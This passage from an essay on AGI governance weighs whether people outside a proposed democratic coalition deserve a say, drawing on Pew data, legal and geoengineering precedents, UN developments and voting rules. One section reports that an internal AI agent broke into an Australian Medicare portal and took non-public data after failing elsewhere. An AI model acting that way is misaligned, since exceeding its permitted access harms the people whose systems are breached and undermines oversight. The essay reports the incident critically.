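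Pew's own summary figure for the 24 countries is the median, 31%, so about half the countries were above it and half below. The 64% figure instead appears to be an average weighted by population. India has about two-fifths of the 24 countries' combined population, and 85% of Indians approved of at least one of the two systems. If so, India accounts for about 35 of the 64 points, and the other 23 countries average about 49%.

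The weighted average is the figure to worry about if every person in the world would have one vote, but the median matters more if every country would. By the median, a typical country is no more authoritarian than the proposed coalition. Either way, the survey covers less than half of humanity and leaves out China.

The difference between rich and poorer countries remains. Pew found that support for authoritarianism was 77% in Indonesia, 67% in Kenya and 32% in the United States (Balachandran, *85% of Indians surveyed by Pew Research Centre backed authoritarianism*). People in the more authoritarian countries also tend to care less about democratic freedoms. Only 47% of Indonesians said it was important for opposition parties to operate freely, compared with 93% of Swedes.

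But people can approve of a strong leader and still want elections. In Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* (2024), majorities in all 24 countries also called representative democracy a good system, with a median of 77%. At least 35% of Indians must therefore have approved of both elected representatives and at least one authoritarian system. When Pew asked people to say in their own words how to improve their democracy, no more than 1% in any country proposed replacing it with something undemocratic. The questions were also about the respondent's own country, so a Kenyan's support for a strong leader in Kenya does not show that she would like one in Washington.

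It is also doubtful that anyone should be denied a vote for holding such opinions. In Britain, 47% of people with below-median incomes approved of an authoritarian system, compared with 27% of people with higher incomes, and nobody concludes that poorer Britons should lose the vote. If attitudes decided membership, Sweden should be among the first countries to join, because only 8% of Swedes approved, but it is not among the eight likely members. About half of the other countries also showed less support for a strong leader than the United States did.

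A better version of the argument concerns governments instead of voters. MacAskill and Hadshar use a simple model in which the leader of any democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If *n* leaders would have to work together to make the project autocratic, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2 to the power *n*, which is 20% for one leader and 0.16% for four.

This model is an argument for a coalition over a single country, but not for a small coalition over a large one. If a fifth government also has to agree, the chance falls further, even if that government is quite likely to be authoritarian. If the chance for the fifth leader is 60%, the combined chance is about 0.1%. Authoritarian members increase the danger when the voting rules let them replace a democracy that would have refused.

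The model also assumes that leaders turn authoritarian independently of one another. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of an international swing towards authoritarianism, which would give each leader a 60% chance of authoritarian impulses, and that without a swing each leader's chance is about 16%. Each leader's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that all four have these impulses rises to about 1.3%, more than eight times the original figure. A commenter on MacAskill and Hadshar's post suggested that, because people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, voters in several democracies might start to behave like one electorate, with a single point of failure.

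Authoritarian members could still do harm without taking over. A government that jails its critics could use a veto to keep protections for dissidents out of the AI's constitution, or use its access to steal the weights. These are good reasons to limit what such a government may block or see, but they do not show that its citizens have no claim to a say.

### Eight orders of magnitude

Forethought also argues that sharing power among several democracies brings most of the benefit of sharing it, and that including everyone else adds little. Moving from one ruler to a system that represents 100 million people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Moving from the coalition's hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people adds only about one more, or 1.9 if the starting point is exactly 100 million.

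The benefit Forethought has in mind is moral diversity. MacAskill and Hadshar think a good future requires people with different moral views to compromise, and that diversity makes it more likely that at least some of those in charge are thoughtful. Both claims seem right, but the returns surely diminish as membership grows, because the ten-millionth Dutch voter is unlikely to bring a moral outlook that none of the others had.

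But the number of people is a poor measure of moral diversity. If 1% of humanity holds some view, a random group of 1,000 people from around the world would miss it only about once in 23,000 draws. Forethought would count such a group as just three orders of magnitude. The coalition's 750 million people would include Hindus and Muslims, but no member country has a Hindu or Muslim majority, and none is in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. If people had to bargain only with those who could outvote or block them, many of the world's moral traditions would have little influence. Adding India would increase the count by less than half an order of magnitude, but it would increase moral diversity much more.

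Even with a better measure of diversity, the argument would not address the claims of the people the coalition excludes. The coalition achieves about 90% of the possible orders of magnitude while leaving out about 91% of humanity. Taking the vote away from every woman in the United States would halve the electorate, which by the same measure is a loss of only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. Women would object mainly that other people were governing them without giving them a vote, not that the country had lost useful diversity. The woman in Nairobi has the same objection, and the fact that 7 billion other people share it does not weaken it.

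Forethought adds that most beings who matter morally will live in the future or are animals or digital minds, so neither a coalition nor a world democracy would represent them. The people a world democracy could add are therefore only a minority of all beings who matter morally, but Kenyans would lose just as much by being left out. If the goal is to make the long-term future go well, exclusion may do less harm than one might fear, but it doesn't follow that outsiders have no claim to be included.

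### Trust and a shared public life

Song and Miller doubt that a worldwide electorate could work as a democracy. Song thinks democracy depends on solidarity, by which she means that people care about one another's interests for their own sake. Citizens need it to deliberate, because someone who gives way on one issue has to trust that others will give way on another. They also need it to support welfare programmes, which keep poorer citizens from losing their political influence. Miller adds that solidarity leads people to obey laws they voted against, so the state does not have to rely mainly on force. Humanity as a whole has much less solidarity than most countries do.

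Song cites studies that find the highest voter turnout in very small countries such as Malta. She also discusses contrary evidence, including a study by Andrew Rose in which larger countries scored higher on standard indices of democracy. She answers that these indices are crude, since one rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, more than a century before Swiss women could vote in national elections. The criticism is fair, but it leaves her with little evidence that size itself is the problem. Nobody has tried an electorate of billions, though India is a democracy with more than 1.4 billion people and many languages.

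Song assumes that the alternative to a worldwide demos is a world of separate states, each governing itself. She rejects a world state partly because Kant warned that one would become a "soulless despotism". She also fears that a world state's greater power to coerce would make corruption at the top more damaging. But if a controlling project already governs the world, the project itself could become the despotism Kant feared. Keeping its membership small would not bring back the separate states that Song wants to protect. Her argument is therefore more a reason to prevent such a project, or to confine it to its own territory, than to let a few countries run it.

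Some of her other objections are also weaker when applied to a controlling project. She argues that the all-affected and all-subjected principles would require a new electorate for each decision, so people would spend much of their time arguing about who should vote. But a controlling project's main decisions affect everyone, so the electorate for them would stay the same. Miller wants political boundaries to enclose people whose basic interests are closely connected, because they are then less likely to split into a permanent majority and minority. He thinks existing states usually meet this condition best. If everyone's safety, income and freedom depended on the same project, humanity would come much closer to meeting it.

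The proposed coalition would also struggle to pass the test. Germans and South Koreans do not share a language, a press or a welfare state, and few of them could name a politician in the other country. If they can run an AGI project together without a shared public life, a lack of solidarity cannot by itself justify leaving out Kenyans. A defender could reply that the members' governments have long experience of working together, which is true and may matter if time is short. Some theorists think that solidarity grows through cooperation, but that could take decades.

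How much solidarity people need also depends on what they are deciding. Running a worldwide welfare state would take a great deal. Agreeing on whether to build AGI, or on a rule against using it to conquer anyone, would take less, because people who feel no affection for one another may still all want to stay alive. Miller accepts that states can negotiate valuable international rules even if no worldwide electorate controls them.

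Song does not deny that outsiders have a legitimate complaint. She suggests that states could limit themselves by treaty or give foreign representatives a voice in their legislatures, though she worries that powerful states would keep that representation token. She also warns that a dominant country could use world institutions to present its violence as police work. If two powerless seats made a controlling project look legitimate, outsiders might be better off refusing them.

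### Employees and everyone else

William Chan, a political theorist at Cambridge, offers another argument for giving outsiders less than an equal say. In *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace* (*Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*, 2026), he considers proposals to bring the public into AI companies' product development and into the internal bodies that oversee their AI. He argues that companies may listen to outsiders but are justified in giving employees more influence.

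Chan compares employees and outsiders on four points: whether the company's decisions affect them, whether they share its values and culture, whether they are subject to its authority, and whether including them as equals would do some good. Outsiders clearly qualify only on the first. Employees work together, often share an identity, and have to follow managers' instructions or risk losing their jobs. Chan also doesn't think outsiders need equal power for their involvement to be useful. They can test products and offer criticism, and they can learn about AI elsewhere.

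He also argues that people who want more participation face a dilemma. If they ask only for outsiders to have some influence, hardly anyone will disagree, and companies often consult outsiders already. If they ask for equal influence, they have to explain why outsiders should have the same rights as members.

Much of this is convincing for a company with competitors, since a member of the public who dislikes its chatbot can use a rival's. It is less convincing for a company that controls everyone, especially where it relies on subjection. An employee can resign, though she may lose a good income, but the woman in Nairobi has no way to leave a project that has power over the whole world. If being subject to managers gives employees a claim to equal influence, being subject to the project should give her one too.

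She would still lack the employees' solidarity, but under a controlling project this might count against the employees, who could be loyal to one another and indifferent to her. Chan hopes that more democratic workplaces would help employees who care about ethics stand up to managers, but he admits that a united workforce might support unethical uses of AI. In that case, he wants the wider democratic society to restrain the company.

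This remedy is sensible for a company that governs only its own staff, but in a controlling project it would move power from several thousand employees to the host nation's voters and still leave Kenyans outside. Chan's article is not about companies with worldwide power, and he treats membership of the wider democratic society as a much larger question. He argues against giving outsiders an equal claim under ordinary conditions, but his argument does not justify a company ignoring them once it has taken control.

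### Governments that do not represent their people

Even if the people of every country deserve a place in the project, a dictator may have no right to fill that place for them. They never chose him and may be unable to remove him. Giving him a vote could increase his power without giving them any, and if membership came with access to AGI, he could use the AGI to watch them more closely. Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power.

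Whether a dictator's vote would still help his people depends on the decision. If the project is deciding whether to take a serious risk of human extinction, he could die too, so he might vote much as they would. On access to medicine, he might bargain hard and then give what he gets to his supporters. On the political order that follows, he might trade away his people's freedom for a promise to leave him in power. A seat for the state therefore protects people best when the decision affects their rulers in the same way. It would be safer to give a dictator a veto over the decision to build AGI than a vote on the rules for how AI may be used against citizens.

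Elected governments also represent their people imperfectly. Pew Research Center's *How People in 24 Countries Think Democracy Can Improve* reports that a median of 74% across those countries think elected officials do not care what people like them think. This means that even in a democracy, a seat for the state gives citizens only a weak say, although they can still vote their government out, unlike people in a dictatorship.

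A rule against unrepresentative governments would also have to apply to the founding members. MacAskill and Hadshar roughly estimate a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian impulses. If an American president stopped holding free elections, the United States would lose its seat under a consistent rule, but the country might be running the data centres by then. Few founders would agree in advance to let other countries judge them, and a rule that only applied to newcomers would mostly protect the founders' power.

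Excluding dictators would also leave their subjects unrepresented. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so excluding its government without a substitute would deny more than a billion people a say because they already have no vote at home. One alternative is to choose ordinary citizens at random, as Song suggests for disputes between countries, but a dictator could stop them from attending or punish their families for what they said. Exiles could speak more freely, though they might have lost touch with people at home. Either group could still know more about what those people want than a foreign government does. If one of these groups took part alongside a dictator's government that had a limited veto, his people would not have to rely on him alone to represent them.

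## What outsiders have obtained in practice

People claimed a say over dangers created in other countries long before anyone worried about AGI, but they rarely got a vote. Outsiders might get four kinds of say. They are *heard* if they can put their objection to whoever decides, and *considered* if the decision-maker has to weigh the objection and explain how it did so. They have a *vote* if their choice counts towards the decision, and a power to *block* if they can stop it.

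### Fallout over the South Pacific

In the early 1970s France was testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over its Polynesian islands, and the wind carried fallout across the South Pacific. On 9 May 1973 Australia took France to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. Australia asked the judges to declare that further atmospheric tests in the region would violate international law and to order France to stop them (*Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)*, 1974). New Zealand brought a parallel case.

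Australia argued that fallout from French nuclear tests landing on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty, including its right to decide whether to expose its people to radiation. It also complained of interference with ships and aircraft on the high seas. In Miller's terms, Australia wanted to shrink the domain of the French decision. It did not ask to join the constituency that made the decision, which would have meant having a vote on French defence policy.

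France replied by letter that the Court was "manifestly not competent". It appointed no representative, filed no arguments and stayed away from the hearings. On 22 June 1973 the Court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory while the case continued. France tested anyway that summer and the next.

During 1974 French officials announced that atmospheric testing would end after that year's series. On 20 December the International Court of Justice held that these public statements bound France in law. It reasoned that Australia therefore had what it wanted, and found by 9 votes to 6 that Australia's claim "no longer had any object", leaving nothing to decide. New Zealand got a similar judgment the same day. The Court also found that Fiji's request to join both cases had lapsed.

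Australia thus got an end to atmospheric tests and a legally binding promise, but no ruling that it had been entitled to either. Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues, in *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, saw no justification for saying that the claim had lost its object. They objected to the majority's premise that Australia only wanted the tests to end. This seems right, since Australia had also asked for a declaration that the tests were unlawful. Such a declaration would have helped Fiji and any other country later exposed to fallout from another country's tests.

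It is unclear how much the lawsuit influenced France's decision. France's explanation was that its weapons programme had advanced far enough to move underground. It continued testing underground until it suspended its tests in 1992, according to The Lawyer's *Nuclear Testing. TIMETABLE OF EVENTS*. When France resumed in 1995, New Zealand went back to the Court, which rejected its request because the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests. An AGI project could keep a promise in the same narrow way. If it promised other countries not to train any model above a certain size, it could look for a way to get the same capabilities from a smaller one.

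Only states can sue in the Court, so the Polynesians living nearest to the explosions could not bring a case themselves, and the state that represented them was the one setting off the bombs. A government that speaks for outsiders in one dispute may also impose the danger in another. Australia had earlier approved and taken part in British and American atmospheric tests, as the legal scholar Bishop notes in his digest of the judgment.

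Australia got a hearing from the judges but not from France. It briefly had a court order that should have blocked the tests, but the order failed because nobody could make France obey it.

### A balloon flight from Kiruna

The second precedent went better for the objectors, who had less formal standing than Australia. Harvard's Keutsch Group was developing SCoPEx, an experiment that would release a small amount of particles into the stratosphere to see how well they reflected sunlight. It planned a first flight for June 2021 from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, to test the balloon's equipment without releasing anything. The group had chosen Sweden largely for practical reasons, since an American operator had cancelled and no other could offer an early-summer launch that year with a landing on land.

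On 21 February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in Scandinavia, and three Swedish environmental groups demanded that the organisers cancel the flight. The council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* argues that dimming the sun could have catastrophic consequences and that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large. *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight*, by campaigners at Geoengineering Monitor, adds the legal claim that the project violated the Saami's right to free, prior and informed consent under the UN declaration on Indigenous rights.

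The Saami Council had no vote on the flight and no recognised veto, but the Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that ran the launch site, could veto it. In its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021), the company required that the flight be legal and "ethically appropriate" and that Harvard's advisory committee recommend it. At the end of March 2021, the company called off the flight, in agreement with Harvard, after talking to geoengineering experts, the committee and other interested parties. The researchers accepted a suspension until the committee had consulted the Swedish public, including Indigenous people. The project ended in March 2024.

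Kahn and Levien (2021) report in *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun* that David Keith, one of the Harvard professors, did not think the objection was a good one. He said that most climate scientists did not share the Council's view of the risks, that the team had consulted Swedish researchers and the government, and that it had offered the Council a conversation. Åsa Larsson-Blind, the Council's vice president, conceded that the first flight carried limited risk, but she objected to it as part of a larger effort to develop the technology. People who object to AGI often argue similarly that a training run may be harmless in itself and still bring a dangerous system closer.

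She also explained why the Council had turned down the meeting. Others often misuse consultation with Indigenous peoples, she said, because agreeing to talk looks like agreeing to the plan with a few adjustments. People who are heard but cannot refuse run this risk, and Song's worry about token seats in world institutions is similar. But refusing to talk only works for people who have another way to stop the project, and the Saami had one only because a third party with a veto cared what they thought.

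This veto was easy to use partly because the Swedish company lost very little by giving up one balloon flight. The project was also at an early stage, and its scientists wanted to look responsible. They needed someone else's launch site, whereas the billionaire in Stephenson's novel owns his own gun. An AI company that trains models in its own data centres has no such partner for outsiders to persuade.

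The veto also depended on where the balloon would take off, not on whom the technology might eventually harm. A farmer in Bangladesh has as much at stake in changes to sunlight as a reindeer herder in Kiruna, but no company near the farmer had been asked to launch the balloon. Keith told the *New York Times* that the team was considering a move to the United States, where Swedish objections would have counted for less.

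Harvard's committee might have given such people a better channel. Talati, who co-chaired it from 2022, thinks it succeeded in part and left useful guidance for future experiments. But Harvard set up the committee after the researchers had spent a few years designing the experiment, and intended it for a flight inside the United States. Talati says the researchers did not apply all of the committee's guidance.

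### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

Australia again became an affected outsider in June 2026. Unlike in 1973, when it knew about the tests it wanted to stop, it did not know there was anything to object to.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and took both public and non-public data.

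OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. They told the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff noticed the email the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The damage seems to have been slight. OpenAI's reviewers found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor. Australia had troublingly little chance to influence any of it. OpenAI decided in private to run an agent with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and to let it reach the internet. Australians bore part of the risk without knowing that it existed. For about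 eight weeks OpenAI may not have known either, and for four more it knew and did not tell them. A right to be heard would not have helped Australians during that time, because they did not know there was anything to discuss.

After Albanese announced the breach at the United Nations, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), he said that staff could now immediately stop training if a model went online in a way it should not, and that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of such incidents. Asked whether one of its models could breach Australian water, gas or oil facilities, he said the company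 did not know, because it would depend on each operator's security.

OpenAI heard Australia's concerns and, judging by the new precautions, considered them, but only after the breach and because it chose to cooperate. It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. OpenAI also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a rich country's government. A country with few paying customers might have received little more than the email.

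### Using a market as leverage

Australia now wants to turn this goodwill into legal obligations. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that in November the government announced plans for a regulator that would apply binding safety standards to every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development, manage serious risks and notify the government quickly of misaligned behaviour, and would face penalties for refusing independent checks. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government has accepted all 18 recommendations of its own review, including one to consider reforming the criminal law. The review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models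 from doing harm.

The planned standards go further than ordinary product regulation because they would make access to the Australian market depend on how a company behaves while training models in another country. A rule about the safety of products sold in Australia would not have covered the agent that broke into the portal, because that agent was not for sale anywhere.

There is some reason to think a country of Australia's size can do this. Since December 2025 its online safety commissioner has been enforcing a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, and the companies it binds are mostly American. But age checks cost little compared with changing how a company trains a frontier model. The AI legislation is not due until 2027, and the government has not said how large the penalties would be. If the standards became expensive enough, a company could stop selling to Australia's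 27 million people. Even if the company complied in full, Australia would have a right to be told of incidents and to have models checked, but no right to stop the company from building AGI.

Countries with large markets would have much more influence if they acted together. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) urges every country to license AI developers and shut out those that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. If most large economies adopted such licensing, a company that depends on sales would have to take the rules into account, but a state project that did not need the revenue might not.

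The existing channels give outside governments different kinds of say over different things:

| Channel | Kind of say | Over what |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating products at home | Blocking | Sales in that country, and training abroad only as a condition of sale |
| Withholding supplies | Blocking, for the few states with something irreplaceable | The project's growth |
| Inquiries after an incident | Being heard, and sometimes considered | Past conduct and new precautions |
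| UN scientific panel | Being heard, through experts | What the evidence on AI shows |
| UN Global Dialogue | Being heard | Any matter a government raises |
| UN General Assembly | Voting | Resolutions that bind nobody outside the UN |
| UN Security Council | Voting for 15 members, blocking for five of them | Measures that can bind all states |

Most countries have no way to vote on whether anyone builds AGI. The closest substitute is the power to withhold supplies, which only a few states have. Those states, such as the Netherlands, might use it to gain a place inside a project, and they would then have less reason to use it on behalf of anyone else.

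Some African governments have pointed to their minerals as leverage. At the General Assembly in September 2026, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo linked AI infrastructure to cobalt, of which her country is the largest producer. South Africa's foreign minister tied his demand for an African role in writing the rules to the continent's critical minerals. Their position is weaker than the Dutch one because most cobalt goes into batteries, chips contain very little of it, and a wealthy buyer can stockpile a metal far more easily than it can copy the machines that make advanced chips. A cut-off would also hurt the Congolese economy long before it slowed an AI company. The minerals may be more useful in bargaining for factories and training, which is roughly what both governments asked for.

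### A seat at the table

The United Nations General Assembly set up two bodies on AI in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individual experts rather than as government delegates. They assess the evidence, and their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel cannot compel a company to hand over information or stop a training run. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and civil society groups to discuss the subject. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027.

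Both give outsiders a hearing they did not have before. UN Secretary-General António Guterres says in Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The Dialogue comes close to providing one, but it has no power over anyone's data centres. Some groups outside government think such seats are irrelevant. According to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while poorer countries supply labour, minerals, land and water without a say in the result. The Forum and its partner, the Global South Alliance, conclude that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy", and complain that the many AI summits have not dealt with this.

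AI dominated the opening of the General Assembly in the week of 21 September. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) counted 128 delegations that raised the subject, compared with only five delegations four years earlier. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, came close to stating the all-affected principle when she said that AI "will affect every State" and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects her remarks along with those of ten other governments. An opportunity to shape the rules could mean anything from a speech to a veto, and a head of government who wants wide support has good reason not to specify which.

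At a Security Council session on 23 September, the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected more specifically to receiving standards that developing countries had not adequately helped to write. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the same session and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Company executives could thus address the only UN body able to bind every state, although most governments had no seat on it.

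The scientific panel warned on the Monday that existing safeguards were "unravelling". On the same day 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, called for testing before deployment, independent evaluation and work towards an international institution. On the Tuesday President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI and dismissed concern about its risks as a "hoax". The United States, which hosts most of the leading projects, had the chance to hear the objections but declined to consider them. It could also veto any Security Council resolution requiring it to consider them, as could China.

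Kenya's government was not among the eleven that Jahangir and Hendrix quoted. It did co-sign a declaration that week on cooperation among states and UN reform, but the declaration was not specifically about AI. That is roughly all the woman in Nairobi has obtained so far.

### Pacing and gatekeeping

The excluded governments wanted different things and would have split in a vote on whether to slow AI down. Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI. Nigeria's vice president, speaking for President Tinubu, said that his country would not "surrender our technological future to paranoia". Argentina's president opposed any regulation in advance, and India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

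Pakistan took a position between them. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control who gets the technology.

As with a ban on building AGI, much depends on whether a slowdown binds the leading companies as strictly as everyone else, and on who can end it. Pakistan could reasonably support a limit that applied to everyone and that an international body could lift. It would have much less reason to support the same limit if Washington alone could lift it. Countries that see a slowdown as a trick will try to get round it, so governments that want one for safety's sake have a practical reason to give countries like Pakistan a part in running it.

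*China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) describes how Beijing courted developing countries at its World AI Conference in July 2026 with training, infrastructure and a bid for more influence over global rules. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the conference that governance should not begin with regulation, because countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy. He said Mongolia was ready to develop AI with others, including China. Beijing has also been promoting a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which it first proposed in 2025 and wants to base in Shanghai.

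The new organisation might let its members vote on its own programmes, but they would have no vote on what Chinese laboratories train unless China agreed to be bound, and the organisation would have no authority over American laboratories. The most direct benefit of China's offer to developing countries is a second supplier. A government that dislikes an American company's terms can ask a Chinese company what it would charge, as long as both countries remain serious competitors.

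## Proposals for giving outsiders a say

Competition between suppliers gives outsiders bargaining power only while it lasts. Several writers have proposed defining outsiders' position in advance, in the rules of the AGI project. Outsiders' influence would then depend on the voting rule, because 10% of the votes may be decisive under one rule and have no effect under another.

### A project run by the United Nations

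Forethought and Bostrom both discuss a UN-run AGI project, mainly to compare it with the plans they prefer, and neither works out its rules. Such a project could borrow the voting rules of either of two existing UN bodies. According to Forethought's rough survey, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), the General Assembly decides by majority with one vote per member, while the Security Council needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from its five permanent members.

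If the project gave each country one vote, as the UN General Assembly does, all 193 members would vote, and almost everyone on Earth would live in a country with a vote. Kenya would have 0.5% of the votes and 0.7% of the people, but its share is this close to fair only because its population is roughly average. The seven most populous countries, with just over half of humanity, would have seven votes, while the 97 least populous, with less than 4%, would have a majority. Forethought's note on world government objects that about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. The number of UN members that small is closer to 60, but the objection is sound, because the all-affected principle cannot justify giving someone in Tuvalu roughly 150,000 times the vote of someone in India.

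One country, one vote makes more sense as a way to respect self-determination, because it treats every people as an equal party to common rules. It also gives a vote to every state whose citizens the project might coerce, so it satisfies the all-subjected principle, at least where governments represent their people. But Kenya would still need protection if a majority of other countries voted to run its affairs.

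Under the Security Council's rule, most countries would have no vote most of the time, and the United States and China could each block any substantive decision. How bad this is for outsiders depends on whether the project may proceed without the Council's permission. If it needs permission for each large training run, a single veto stops the project, so quarrels among the great powers give the woman in Nairobi some protection. If it may go ahead until the Council orders it to stop, a single veto can block that order.

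Forethought's survey also describes a compromise used by the International Seabed Authority, which governments set up to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining before it became possible. The Authority's council contains groups of states with different interests, and some decisions need both two-thirds of the council and a majority within each group. An AGI project could have one group for countries that host data centres, another for those that supply chips, and a third for everyone else. Outsiders could then block a decision but not impose one. However, without weighted voting, the Authority failed to get the United States to join.

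An AGI project without the United States would lack most of the leading developers. Bostrom doubts that the current leaders would agree to hand control to a body with staff from nearly 200 countries, or that such a body could keep secrets. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives a historical reason for doubt. In August 1962 the US passed a law to create a global satellite network with other countries. Within a month it had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations, because it feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and expected developing countries to favour one vote per country.

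### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single, highly secure institution with sole permission to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10^24 computing operations. This limit was strict even then, since by Belfield's estimate OpenAI had used 20 times as many operations to train GPT-4, which was already on sale.

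The United States and China might start the consortium with a few supporters, but every country could join. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines. Countries that stayed out or broke the rules would face export controls on advanced chips.

It is much less clear what a country could do once it had joined. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) gives the consortium's purpose as democratic oversight of advanced AI, but Hausenloy and colleagues set out no voting rule. Kenya might get an equal vote, a vote weighted by money, or only an annual report. It would also see little of the work, because the consortium would vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. Judged by the all-affected principle, MAGIC includes the right people, but how much say they would have is unknown.

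The proposal does somewhat better under the all-subjected principle, since the ban would apply in Kenya only if Kenya signed the treaty, although a country that needs chips might feel it had little choice. The consortium would be exempt from the ban, so the effect on self-determination would depend on who controlled the consortium. The most useful protection for outsiders is that the consortium would have to stop building if it could not prove that its systems were safe. However, the proposal does not specify who would judge the proof.

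### A coalition modelled on Intelsat

Forethought is much more exact about votes. It models its plan on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the eight likely coalition members named earlier plus New Zealand, about 755 million people in all, or 9% of humanity. They would ban large training runs outside the project, hire one or more companies to build AGI, and divide the equity like this:

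- 52% to the United States
- 15% to the other eight founders together
- 10% to all countries in good standing, half of it in equal amounts per country and half by population
- 23% for sale in stages to new members, including companies

Shareholders vote according to their equity, except that companies get no votes. A simple majority decides ordinary questions, which deliberately lets the United States decide them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as letting other countries influence a fairly small number of decisions while the US runs the project day to day.

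Those few decisions include the limits on the AI's constitution, when to deploy a model or release its weights, whom to keep out, and any amendment to the treaty. Each requires two-thirds of the votes. The founders have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than they need, so if they agree among themselves, they can pass any of these decisions even if the other 33% all vote against it. Outsiders' votes would matter only if a founder with more than a third of a percentage point did not vote with the others.

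Founders can block decisions far more easily. Forethought's main plan, though not its draft treaty, also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and New Zealand, which have only about 90 million people between them, could therefore together block a major decision, while the more than 7 billion people outside the coalition could not.

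It is unclear whether the reserved 10% carries votes. The draft treaty ties votes to equity, which suggests it does. But the treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and non-members in good standing get only "a fraction of the profits". The governing board would also seat only countries that had provided more than 1% of the investment, and the reserved shares go to countries that have invested nothing. The text seems to fit non-voting shares somewhat better.

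The answer and the buyer of the 23% both matter, because shares without votes raise everyone else's percentage of the vote. The table assumes that a majority means a majority of the votes that can be cast.

| Shares that carry votes | US share of votes | All founders' share | Stake ratio that would justify the US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | 67% | 25 |
| All but the reserved 10% | 58% | 74% | 31 |
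| All but the 23% for sale | 68% | 87% | 47 |
| Only the founders' | 78% | 100% | 79 |

The third row describes the project before it sells any of the 23%, or after companies have bought the full 23%. In the third and fourth rows, the United States has more than two-thirds of the votes, so it could amend the treaty alone under the draft, which leaves out the requirement for six founders.

The last column uses the earlier formula for votes in proportion to stakes. For a US share of 52%, the ratio is (0.52 × 0.958) / (0.48 × 0.042), or about 24.7. Even on the reading most favorable to outsiders, the American share is proportionate only if the average American has about 25 times as much at stake as the average person elsewhere. For the risk of human extinction, the ratio of stakes should be close to 1. The plan also gives each American about four times the voting weight of a citizen of another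 founding country, and more than 100 times that of someone whose only share comes from the reserved 10%.

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* argues that the main obstacle to good voting rules is intellectual, because it is hard to design a system that both decides efficiently and protects its members. For an AGI project, the obstacle looks more political. Suppose the founders kept 66% and outsiders had 34%, all of it with votes. The founders would then need some outside support for every major decision, but the United States could still carry every ordinary one. ITER, an international project to develop fusion power, shares votes much more widely, though fusion is a much smaller prize than AGI. Its members include the US, China, Russia, India and the European Union, and the EU has the largest share of the votes, at only 45%.

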